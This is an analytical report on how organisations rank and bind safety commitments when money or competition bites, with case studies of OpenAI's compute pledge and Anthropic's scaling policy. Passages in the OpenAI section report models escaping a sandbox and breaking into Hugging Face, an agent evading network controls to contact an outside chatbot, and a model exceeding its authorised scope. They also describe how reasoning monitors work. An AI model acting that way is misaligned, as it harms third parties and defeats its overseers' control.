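# Ranking and keeping safety commitments when money is short: AI developers and other high-risk sectors

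## Ranking safety work before money runs short

A safety commitment is a stated promise to do, fund or refrain from something in order to reduce harm. Oil refiners, electric utilities, government agencies and the companies that train the most capable AI models (frontier AI developers) all make such promises. Keeping them usually takes money or time, because organizations have to pay inspectors, replace old pipes or delay sales until a product has been tested. When money runs short, managers have to decide which promises to keep in full.

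Some organisations make part of that decision beforehand by drawing up a priority ranking, which sets out which safety work gets money first and loses it last. Oregon ranked medical treatments on the same principle. A ranking helps only if managers follow it once money runs short, so enforcement matters too. A commitment is binding when someone else can enforce it, so that the organisation either cannot drop it alone or would face serious consequences for doing so. Legal duties are usually binding in this sense, but promises in press releases rarely are.

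### Why decide early

The case for deciding early is that cutting safety work saves money before it causes any harm. A manager who cancels an inspection sees the saving in this quarter's accounts. The harm that the inspection would have prevented may never come, or may come years later, when another manager may hold the job.

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed and interviewed more than 400 executives for *The economic implications*, and 78 per cent admitted to giving up long-term value to smooth earnings. The Fuqua School of Business' summary of the results, *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, adds that 55 per cent of the surveyed firms would delay a project to avoid missing an earnings target, even at a loss of value. Companies also reported deferring maintenance. These answers concern corporate spending in general, but deferred maintenance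 at a refinery or power station is also a safety matter.

Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, explain why such cuts are tempting. They drew on more than a dozen case studies in industries including chemicals, oil and semiconductors. A supervisor who defers preventive maintenance gets a "grace period". Output rises because the machines no longer stop for scheduled work, and the maintenance bill falls. Later the machines wear out, and breakdowns take up working time, leaving even less for maintenance. Repenning and Sterman studied manufacturing performance, where the consequences appear within months or a few years. With rare accidents, the grace period can last much longer, since a plant may run on neglected equipment for a decade without a disaster.

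A mathematical model by Rahmandad, Repenning and Henderson (2014), in *Making the Numbers?*, shows how the delay arises. They treat a firm's capability (its skills, its well-kept equipment, its reputation) as a stock that managers can build up or neglect but cannot set directly. In simplified notation:

rate of change of C = p × e − d × C

Here C is the present capability, e the effort spent maintaining it, p the productivity of that effort, and d the rate at which capability erodes. If d is 0.2 a year, for illustration, a firm that stops all maintenance saves the entire maintenance budget at once, but its capability falls gradually, to about 82 per cent of its starting level after one year and about 37 per cent after five.

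The model also has a tipping threshold. While capability stays above it, a firm can shift effort towards short-term revenue in bad times and suffer little lasting damage. Below it, weak capability reduces revenue, managers respond by shifting still more effort to revenue, and capability declines faster. A manager who has made several cuts without consequences may therefore know very little about what the next one will do. Rahmandad and colleagues conclude that practices that protect investment in capability during downturns are likely to be a key source of lasting good performance. This result is theoretical and concerns commercial capability. It does not measure how often safety cuts end badly, but it does give a reason to decide the order of cuts in a good year.

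The economist Thomas Schelling (1982) discussed how people restrain their own later behaviour in a lecture, *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*. A traveller who knows he will be tempted to watch the late film asks for a hotel room without a television. Schelling had individuals in mind, but a finance director who expects to be tempted to take the inspection money next year is in much the same position. However, somebody else may be finance director by then, with less reason to honour the plan.

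### Two kinds of financial pressure

A budget shortage is financial pressure from having less money to spend than planned, for example because revenue falls, a grant ends or a legislature cuts an appropriation. Competitive pressure arises because safety work makes an organization lose sales, time or position against its rivals, and it can be severe even when cash is plentiful. An AI developer with billions in the bank may still hurry its tests if a rival is about to release a similar model.

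A promise may survive a shortage of money but fail under competition, or the reverse. Holding a product back until its tests are complete takes little cash, so a budget cut hardly affects that promise, but every week of delay may lose customers to a competitor. A rich company with aggressive rivals can easily keep its promise to maintain a monitoring team of thirty people, but any company whose revenue has collapsed will find that hard. The remedies also differ. Ring-fenced money, which an organisation may spend only on a named purpose, protects the team's salaries but doesn't give the company more time to test its product.

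Schelling (1956) analysed the logic of rivalry decades earlier in *An Essay on Bargaining*, which considers two parties who would both gain from mutual restraint, although each would gain more by breaking its word while the other kept it. In one example, each party agrees to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second has a reason not to pay, and the other party, knowing this, may refuse to go first. If they must act at the same time, both need to be able to make enforceable promises. If they can't, they can split the donation into many small instalments, so that neither risks more than one instalment on the other's good faith. A company that makes a safety promise only to itself does not solve this problem. But a single organisation can do a good deal on its own about a budget shortage, including ranking its safety work.

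### How a funding line works

Each year the risk management department of the South Texas Project, a nuclear power plant, draws up a priority list of perhaps 50 projects from about 600 and presents it to the plant's owners. Morton, in *My Approach to Research*, a set of slides on his work as an engineer at Northwestern University, describes a "blue line" across this list that can shift during the year. The general term used here is "funding line", meaning the point on a ranked list below which nothing is funded at the current budget. The people who rank the projects do not need to know the budget in advance, and when it changes, the order of cuts is already set.

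A hypothetical example with four measures shows the method and its faults. The expected loss a measure averts is the average harm it prevents, weighted by how likely each harm is.

| Measure | Cost | Expected loss averted | Averted per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (monitoring) | 40 | 200 | 5 |
| B | 30 | 120 | 4 |
| C (response team) | 20 | 60 | 3 |
| D | 10 | 20 | 2 |

With a budget of 100, the organisation pays for every measure and averts 400. Suppose the budget then falls to 60. Under a strict line, managers go down the list and stop at the first measure they cannot afford. They pay 40 for A, which leaves 20, and stop at B because it costs 30. This averts 200 and leaves 20 unspent. If they skip B and pay for C, they spend the full 60 and avert 260.

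Under a looser rule, managers would skip any item that does not fit the remaining budget and carry on down the list. In this example the rule produces the best selection at every budget from 10 to 100, in steps of ten, though it cannot guarantee that in general. It also makes the order of cuts less predictable. The best selection is A and B at a budget of 70 but A and C at 60, so C gains money because the budget has fallen. At 40 the best choice is A alone, and at 30 it is B alone. Morton quotes Brown and colleagues, who called this a "serious flaw" of prioritised lists in a 2006 paper on defending critical infrastructure. A list implies that the best set of five actions is the best set of four plus one more, when "the two sets may have nothing in common".

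An outsider can check in a minute whether the strict line was followed, an advantage this arithmetic leaves out. Under the looser rule, a manager who dislikes B can inflate its cost estimate until B no longer fits the budget.

The ranking can also fail when measures depend on one another. Suppose monitoring (A) is useless without responders (C), so that A averts its 200 only if C is also funded. Under the strict line, a budget of 60 funds only A and averts nothing. At 70, managers who follow the list fund A and B and avert 120, all of it through B, while A, C and D would avert 280 for the same sum. Better estimates for each measure would not help, because the mistake is scoring them one at a time. The simplest fix is to rank A and C as a single package that costs 60 and averts 260.

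Louis Anthony Cox makes a related criticism of ranking by priority in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* (*Risk Analysis*, 2009). Two common pieces of advice are to choose the set of activities that brings the greatest benefit and to work down a priority list until the money runs out. Cox argues that they conflict when the risk reductions are uncertain and correlated, meaning that they tend to succeed or fail together.

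Suppose that A and B, from the same four measures, each have an even chance of working and avert 400 and 240 when they work, so their averages are still 200 and 120. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that the 70 units spent on them avert nothing is one in four. If both rely on the same detection software, they succeed or fail together, and the chance is one in two. The combined average is 320 in both cases, so a ranking based on averages would be the same. An organisation that dreads the worst outcome should prefer measures that do not share a point of failure. Cox finds that scoring systems in homeland security, environmental risk management and computer security, among other fields, ignore such correlations. He recommends portfolio optimisation, in which analysts choose the whole set of measures together.

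That advice is hard to follow. A list of 50 projects contains 1,225 pairs, any of which might interact, and few safety departments could estimate every interaction. Investors face the same problem, and errors in their estimates can cancel out the gain from optimising. A simple ranking is good enough when the measures work more or less independently and each takes a small share of the budget. If managers rank projects by loss averted per unit of cost, and no project takes more than 2 per cent of the budget, a strict line leaves less than 2 per cent unspent. That money could not have averted more loss per unit of cost than the money above the line, so the total loss averted is at most about 2 per cent below the best possible. In the four-measure example, where B alone would take half of the reduced budget, the strict line lost 60 out of a possible 260.

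All of this assumes meaningful numbers, but many organisations instead rank hazards with verbal labels or a risk matrix, a grid that sorts hazards by frequency and severity. Cox warned that a matrix can perform worse than random choice when the more frequent hazards are less severe. Six years later, according to *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, the public-health literature showed little sign that practitioners had acted on the warning. Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, prefers simple, fully quantitative models, whose results managers then review and correct with their own judgment.

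### Four grades of binding

Even a good ranking is of little use if managers can discard it at will. In his lecture, Schelling cites the legal principle that "one may not contract with himself." The recipient of a promise can always release the person who made it, so a person can cancel a promise to himself at any time. Schelling calls such a promise a vow. Safety commitments range from something close to a vow to a legal duty, and fall roughly into four grades.

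A public statement, such as a speech or a press release, is the weakest kind of commitment. Courts will not normally order a company to do what it announced, though a regulator may punish a statement that misled investors or customers. Employees, customers and journalists are left to enforce the promise, and a company that breaks it loses reputation. The damage can be considerable, but only if outsiders can see both the promise and the result, as Schelling notes in the 1956 essay. In his example, the American agency that ran Marshall Plan aid declared in 1950 that it would give more to countries with sound policies and less to the others. It had not settled the base figures, so nobody could tell afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything. A pledge of computing power for safety, such as OpenAI's, has the same problem if outsiders do not know the company's total computing power.

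An internal policy that the company can amend is somewhat firmer. The board or a safety committee can insist that managers follow it, and a manager who ignores it may lose a bonus or a job. But the company as a whole can rewrite the policy, which takes a board vote and may require a published explanation or lead to some resignations. A slow procedure has some value. Schelling observes that legislatures require second readings and public notice, and these delays stop any impulse that fades before they end, but a budget shortage may last for years.

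A charter or contract gives someone outside management the right to enforce a commitment. A lender, insurer, customer or donor can sue over a contract, and shareholders or directors can often sue over a charter, the company's founding document, depending on the law. A company that breaks the commitment may have to pay damages and legal fees, and a court sometimes orders it to perform. A donor may also be able to recover ring-fenced money. In the essay, Schelling treats the "right" to be sued as an advantage, since few people would lend to a company they could not take to court.

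One weakness of contracts, however, is that the other party can agree to release the company, perhaps for a payment. Making the same bargain with many parties makes a release more expensive. The other party must also have a reason to enforce the contract. Schelling remarks that an investor will pursue a debt, but nobody has a reason to pursue a man who vowed to do twenty push-ups before breakfast. Similarly, a lender may have little reason to enforce a safety clause in a loan agreement if it expects repayment whether or not the company complies. Neighbours who would suffer from an accident have a stronger reason to enforce such a clause, but they are usually not parties to the contract.

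Statute is the firmest grade of commitment. Regulators and prosecutors can enforce it, and some laws also let injured people sue. A violation can bring fines, closure, loss of a licence or, in serious cases, prison. To escape the duty, a company has to persuade a legislature to change the law, which is slow and public. Schelling makes a similar point about American negotiators, whose position is firm when a law limits them and Congress clearly won't reconvene in time to change it. A statute can also bind a company's rivals, which removes much of the competitive pressure to cut corners. But a legal duty doesn't supply the money to meet it, so a bankrupt utility required to replace its pipes still has to find someone to pay for them. And if the regulator has no inspectors, a statute may constrain a company less than a contract with an attentive insurer.

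### Firm promises and mistaken ones

Making a promise harder to break also makes it harder to correct if it was a mistake. Suppose monitoring system A turns out to miss the failures that matter most. If a contract or law guarantees its 40 units, two-thirds of a 60-unit budget must still go to it.

Schelling argues in his 1956 essay that a commitment gets its strength from a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice", and that every visible loophole weakens it. He advises defining limits objectively, with little left to judgment, because both sides may prefer to overlook a violation when it is time to punish it. A regulator whose only sanction is to close a large employer will be tempted to overlook violations. Schelling therefore favours small, repeated penalties. A government's threat to deduct a little aid each time an ally misuses funds is more credible than a threat to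 end all aid. The same reasoning supports a modest fine for every missed safety inspection.

Schelling's 1982 lecture considers people who bind themselves to a commitment and later have a good reason to abandon it. A man arranges to pay a forfeit if anyone catches him smoking, then learns that he is terminally ill, that someone has developed a harmless tobacco, or that he is not susceptible to the hazard. Schelling asks how to design an exit from "a commitment that was skillfully designed to make it impossible to back out" without leaving that exit open to abuse. He also worries that the "wrong self" may act first and use the law to protect its bad habits. Similarly, the department that writes an organisation's ranking could entrench its own projects. Schelling offers no general solution and recommends cautious experiments with safeguards.

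His account does suggest some practical compromises. An organisation can commit itself to an aim, such as detecting a given type of failure within an hour, so that it can replace a bad tool without breaking its word. It can state in advance which discoveries would justify changing a commitment, and rule out a shortage of money as a reason. Or it can require the consent of someone who gains nothing from the money saved. This last option is demanding because the outsider must know enough to recognise a real mistake and be independent enough to refuse a manager who is merely short of cash.

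## OpenAI's pledge of computing power for safety

In July 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, promised a share of its compute to safety research. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, run and study AI models, and researchers can't run their experiments without it. OpenAI made the promise in a public statement, the weakest of the four grades of binding.

In *Introducing Superalignment*, a post of 5 July 2023, OpenAI said that over four years it would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the alignment of superintelligence. Superintelligence means hypothetical AI much smarter than any human, and alignment means getting such a system to follow human intent. The post introduced a research team, Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The team's central plan was to build an automated alignment researcher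 about as able as a human one, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work, so a shortage of chips would have damaged the plan.

### What the wording left open

OpenAI did not state in the post how much compute it had secured, so outsiders could not work out how many chips 20 per cent meant. The words "to date" also limited the promise to compute secured by July 2023, so anything OpenAI bought later did not count. The South China Morning Post left out this limit when it wrote that OpenAI was giving a fifth of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which makes the promise sound much bigger. Leike said that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

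Even a reader who noticed the fixed base could interpret the pledge in two ways. Suppose OpenAI had secured a total of 100 units of computing work, where one unit is one chip running for a year. Then the pledge amounted to 20 units, or 5 a year in equal instalments. But if OpenAI had secured 100 chips and set aside 20 of them for four years, safety researchers would get 20 units a year, or 80 in all. The table compares these readings with the newspaper's version, assuming that OpenAI uses 100 units in the first year and triples its annual total each year.

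| Year | Total compute | 5 units a year | 20 units a year | 20% of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5% | 20% | 20 units |
| 2 | 300 | 1.7% | 6.7% | 60 units |
| 3 | 900 | 0.6% | 2.2% | 180 units |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 540 units |
| All four | 4,000 | 20 units (0.5%) | 80 units (2%) | 800 units (20%) |

The tripling is an illustration, but any fast growth has the same effect. On the narrowest reading, OpenAI could keep its pledge while using half a per cent of its four-year compute on the problem. The broadest reading would require forty times as much. Promising a fixed amount is not unreasonable, since a company can plan for it and a small research team may have no use for 540 units. But such a pledge did not entitle safety research to more compute as OpenAI grew.

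The schedule was also unspecified. One person familiar with the team told the journalist Jeremy Kahn that nobody had explained whether to expect equal amounts each year or a little for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. If OpenAI had provided 2 units in each of the first three years, it would have had to provide 14 in the fourth, about half a per cent of that year's total in the example. Waiting also saves money when computing gets cheaper. If prices fall 30 per cent a year, a unit in year four costs about a third of what it did in year one.

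OpenAI first linked the 20 per cent of compute to the new team. Later in the post, it described the team as its main bet in basic research but said it expected "many teams to contribute". It also said the team's work was in addition to existing efforts to make ChatGPT safer and to reduce misuse, bias and other harms. One reasonable reading is that the compute was for anyone at OpenAI working on aligning superintelligence, but not for the staff who kept ChatGPT from giving harmful answers.

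Nobody had the job of checking. OpenAI did not name an auditor or offer to report its progress in the post.

### The dispute over delivery

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it. Sutskever and Leike had just resigned, and the company reassigned the roughly 25 people who remained. Days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) in Fortune magazine cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work and reported that the team had never received the promised compute.

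OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" compute between reviews. According to Kahn's sources, the team got far less than 20 per cent in the regular budget, and executives routinely turned down its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among the decision-makers. Neither responded to Kahn's questions, and OpenAI did not comment. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

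Leike gave part of this account under his own name, writing after he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned after a staff revolt, but Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue successfully for its chips. On this account, the pledge worked only while a powerful executive supported it. Another source disagreed and said the shortage dated from the team's first days, which would mean the pledge never worked, even with Sutskever's support.

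Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. They were well placed to know which requests executives had refused, but they may have known less about OpenAI's total compute, or about other teams' alignment work that could also count towards the pledge.

If OpenAI had delivered the computing power in equal yearly instalments of 5 units, it would have owed a little over 4 of its 20 units by May 2024. All the sources agreed that the team never came close to 20 per cent of the compute secured by July 2023, but a share well below that could still have been on schedule. Kahn reported no figure for what the team received, so his article does not establish how far behind OpenAI was. The refusals are stronger evidence, because a company that means to deliver later can tell its researchers when to expect the chips, and OpenAI apparently gave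 them no date before it broke up the team.

A group of US senators then asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to give 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety research. OpenAI replied in 2024 that it had promised at least 20 per cent of the resources it "had secured" to AI safety "over a multi-year period". It said it had always meant this to cover safety efforts across the company, and that it was still keeping the commitment. The senators had asked about a share of all OpenAI's compute, but OpenAI answered about a share of a smaller amount and did not point out the difference.

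OpenAI could reasonably argue that it had not promised all the computing power to a single team, since the 2023 post mentioned many teams. But its reply widened the purpose from aligning superintelligence to AI safety in general, and replaced "four years" with an unspecified period. The wider purpose matters most because it would let existing safety work count toward the pledge. Suppose that work on ChatGPT's safety already used 12 of the 20 units in July 2023. Counting that work would leave only 8 units for new work, although OpenAI had presented the new team's work as additional to the work on ChatGPT's safety.

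OpenAI's safety priorities were changing at the same time. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued for a tight feedback loop and rigorous testing. Kahn read this as a shift from theory about future models to testing models in development. Such testing may prevent more harm in the near term. It also fits the wording of the reply to the senators better than that of the original post.

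Staff numbers give a rough idea of how much long-term safety work remained at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as any person), and that only about 16 remained that August. Kokotajlo is a critic of the company, and his count does not show how much compute the staff had, since a smaller group with more chips may run more experiments.

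### Competing for chips

OpenAI was not short of money when its executives refused these requests. In February 2026, when it was valued at 500 billion dollars, its researchers were still competing for chips. *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (Irish Times, 2026), which draws on accounts from ten current and former employees, reports that researchers applied to top executives for computing "credits". People close to the company said that those who did not work on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, often got nothing or too little to test their ideas. In December 2025 Altman had declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT after Google released a stronger model. The competitive pressure is clear, but the employees were describing experimental research in general, not safety in particular.

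Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected their description. He told The Irish Times that most of OpenAI's compute and investment went to long-term, foundational research. Even if that is right, it does not show whether OpenAI kept its safety pledge, because research on more capable models can also be long-term and foundational.

Chen also takes part in something close to a priority ranking. The notes to Core Memory's podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) describe him as helping to decide which ideas get compute and ranking about 300 internal projects. A private ranking can direct chips to good ideas quickly, but it protects safety work only as long as the people doing the ranking want to protect it. Kahn's account suggests that the Superalignment team had to win its compute again every quarter. OpenAI could instead have given its pledge a fixed place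 above the funding line, for example by reserving the first 5 units each year for alignment before Chen and his colleagues ranked anything else.

### What OpenAI gave up in 2026

Two years after the team ended, OpenAI accepted delays and costs that it had not promised in 2023. In July 2026, during tests of their skill at cyberattacks, some of its models escaped their sandbox (an isolated test environment) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. On 7 August, another model, Astra, performed so well in tests that OpenAI could not rule out a "critical" level of cyber risk. Its safety framework reserves that term for models that can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems on their own.

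On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the newest models meant for release. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, staff spent the time strengthening the company's research systems and attacking them to find weaknesses. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested safeguards on smaller ones. The company said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

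The pause caused a short delay. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*, and began releasing Astra on 3 September. Altman had said that he still expected new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. The company told reporters that it had "incurred great cost", but did not say how much. Experts interviewed for Fortune (2026) estimated that the compute used to investigate the Hugging Face attack cost 4 to 15 million dollars. That estimate excludes the cost of the pause itself, and it is tiny compared with the hundreds of billions that OpenAI has committed to infrastructure.

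OpenAI's researchers were also still relying heavily on its models soon after the pause. In a post of 6 September, the company reported that they got 3.1 days of machine work for every day of their own, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The figure does not measure how much work the pause had delayed.

OpenAI announced a second pause after an incident on 20 September, when an agent (an AI system that acts on its own through software tools) got past network controls during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run and said it would pause other work with its most capable models that involved tools, the Press Trust of India reported. It then dropped its plan to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed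 within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on 18 November, gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of the models the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Holding back a finished product is the clearest cost in the episode, though OpenAI has not published an estimate of the lost sales.

Monitoring is a continuing expense. Under OpenAI's August 2026 arrangements, automated monitors read the step-by-step reasoning a model produces before it acts, and classifiers examine its internal state. They pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator that can alert staff. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes and stops the run if staff cannot clear it in that time. The system covers all use of Astra, as well as all training and testing in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier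 model, use software tools. By November OpenAI had extended monitoring of its frontier models to most uses inside and outside the company.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored", as quoted by The Next Web. Inference means running a model rather than adjusting it. If OpenAI used 100 units of compute and monitored 30 units of inference, monitoring would take 6 units, or 1 unit if it monitored only 5. Fortune described the same 20 per cent as an extra burden on "aspects of training". The two descriptions are compatible, because a model has to run to practise its tasks during reinforcement learning, but they do not mean that training as a whole takes a fifth more compute. OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total compute it monitors. It said customers would not pay for the monitoring.

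*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), a TIME article based on an interview with Altman, reported that the company also moved people and chips to safety work. According to a summary of the interview in The Deep View, Altman redirected researchers and a significant amount of compute to alignment and monitoring. The summary gives no percentage, so the amount could be several times the 2023 pledge or only a fraction of it.

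Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought the effort looked genuine but expected how long it lasted to depend partly on market pressure. He had grounds for caution, since OpenAI's safety framework has included a clause that lets the company relax a safeguard if competitors do not apply it. OpenAI was also rewriting that framework in the month of the pause.

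Jakub Pachocki (2026), Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, called in *An Alien Mind* for mandatory safety standards enforced by independent auditors, governments or international bodies. He wrote that OpenAI would hold back further scaling "as needed", but that no developer had solved alignment well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman then proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass humans, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Such limits would also restrain rivals, unlike OpenAI's own pauses, but they would not guarantee safety researchers any compute.

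### Comparing and checking the figures

The 20 per cent figures from 2023 and 2026 measure different things. The first is a share of a fixed stock of compute, which OpenAI promised to devote to research over four years. The second is the running cost of a safeguard relative to the activity it covers, so the amount grows as OpenAI runs its models more. The two figures can't be added together, and the second doesn't prove that OpenAI has met the first. If OpenAI counts monitoring as safety work, some of it may count towards the pledge under the broad definition in the company's reply to the senators. Under the original wording, only work towards aligning superintelligence would count.

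| Claim | What it measures | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| 20% pledge, 2023 | Compute secured by July 2023, spent over four years | The wording, but not the base or the spending |
| Team never near 20%, Kahn | One team's part of the same compute | Leike's public complaint, but no allocation records |
| Majority for long-term research, Chen | OpenAI's compute and investment, including work unrelated to safety | None of the underlying amounts |
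| 20% monitoring cost, 2026 | Extra compute relative to monitored inference | Neither the cost nor the amount monitored |
| GPT-6.1 Astra held back, 2026 | A delayed product | That OpenAI did not release it in October, but not the internal test results |

Only the pledge and the reports about the Superalignment team use the same base, and they differ on who should receive the compute. The claim that a model was withheld is the easiest to check, because customers know whether they can use a product, but they can't tell whether safety was the only reason for the delay. Company reviewers see more of the evidence. OpenAI wrote in its November post that its Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about risk, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Both bodies are part of the OpenAI group, although its agreements with state attorneys general also give public officials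 some leverage.

An auditor with full access would still have to decide what counts as safety research. Pachocki points out that progress on alignment has been closely tied to general progress in AI. One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's answers guide its training. Researchers developed it as an alignment method, but it was also key to training early AI assistants, which became products. OpenAI's current plan to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment raises the same problem on a larger scale. If the company counted the whole project as safety work, it could exceed 20 per cent of its 2023 compute without giving more chips to researchers who look for faults in its models.

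A usable report on the pledge would need to give the total computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, the amount used for the pledge since then, and a breakdown of the work counted toward it. It could leave out the location and type of every chip, which a company might reasonably keep secret, and an auditor could confirm the total in confidence. OpenAI does not appear to have published such a report by December 2026. The original four-year period ends in July 2027, but the "multi-year period" in the company's reply to the senators has no end date.

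## Anthropic's promise to pause, and what replaced it

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first framework in which an AI developer set out how it would test for severe risks and which safeguards those risks would require. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic also promised to pause if its safeguards lagged behind its models' capabilities, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026.

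The policy is an internal rule that Anthropic can amend. The board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that can appoint most directors. No regulator or court enforces the policy, and the only outside penalty for a breach is possible damage to the company's reputation, as TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* pointed out in May 2025.

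### The promise from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic organised the original policy around AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023. ASL-3 covered models that could substantially help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could not train or release a model at a higher level until it had the matching protections. It also promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, which would have meant writing the rules for a dangerous model before building one.

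Anthropic's early policy required it to run its tests every three months, use 1 per cent of compute to draw out a model's full abilities, and keep a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the next dangerous level. In October 2024 the company reviewed its first year and admitted several small breaches, which Anthropic (2026) still lists in its public history of the policy. Staff had finished one round of tests three days late, left some basic techniques out of other tests, and in one domain had not designed the tests to establish the buffer. Anthropic judged that none of these breaches had put anyone at much risk.

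Version 2.0, published with the review, extended the interval between tests to six months and replaced the numerical buffer with a rough forecast. Anthropic extended the interval because the three-month deadline had led staff to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly, and it dropped the sixfold buffer because nobody could predict capabilities precisely enough to support that figure. Still, the company had dealt with two of its breaches by relaxing the rules it had broken.

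In March 2025 Anthropic dropped the promise to define the next level in advance. On 14 May it dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security stop theft by sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had still not fully defined ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated", pointed to the later revisions, and said the current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. However, the original promise had also covered tests that would give early warning of those thresholds.

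The release of Opus 4 is also the best evidence that the policy worked. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic therefore released it with better protection against theft and systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Claude was then bringing in more than $2 billion a year, and Anthropic argued that the threat of being unable to sell a new model gave its staff a reason to finish the safeguards on time. They did, so the company did not have to choose between pausing and breaking its promise.

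### How version 3 sorts commitments

Anthropic rewrote the whole document in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, from its recommendations for the entire industry. It makes this distinction for four kinds of dangerous capability: making known types of chemical or biological weapons, making new types, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and automating research.

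The difference is large for new weapons. Anthropic itself plans to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that even a well-funded team could not misuse the model or steal its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Developers would probably need security close to Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, a level that Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by states. Under the old policy, Anthropic presented some of these stricter measures as its own commitments.

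Anthropic calls the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap "not hard commitments", but promises to grade its progress towards them in public. It also says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot reach it. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met two goals: launching "moonshot" research projects on security, and writing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Launching a project is much easier than finishing it, so outsiders learn little from the grade for the launch goal. But Anthropic then replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects.

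| Kind of commitment | Example | Anthropic's room to fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Company plan | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | It may change the details but not weaken the protection, unless it amends the policy |
| Industry recommendation | Security against theft by states | It need not comply, except in certain scenarios involving competitors |
| Roadmap goal | Research projects on security | It may miss or revise the goal, but has to report this |

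Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with an overall assessment of the danger from its models, including some it uses only internally. It must say when a model poses a serious risk in absolute terms, even if rival models are just as dangerous. If the comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must approve the report. An outside review is mandatory only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information a reader would need to judge the risk.

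Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1, in April, stated more clearly that the company could pause in any circumstances it chose. Version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, reduced the number of employees entitled to read the full Risk Report. Previously all staff with regular clearance could read it, but now at least 200 people must have access and the rest get a lightly edited version. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of the information and the company's growth. Even if those reasons are good, the change makes a misleading report less likely to be noticed, because employees are among the few people who could notice one.

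### A ranking without a budget

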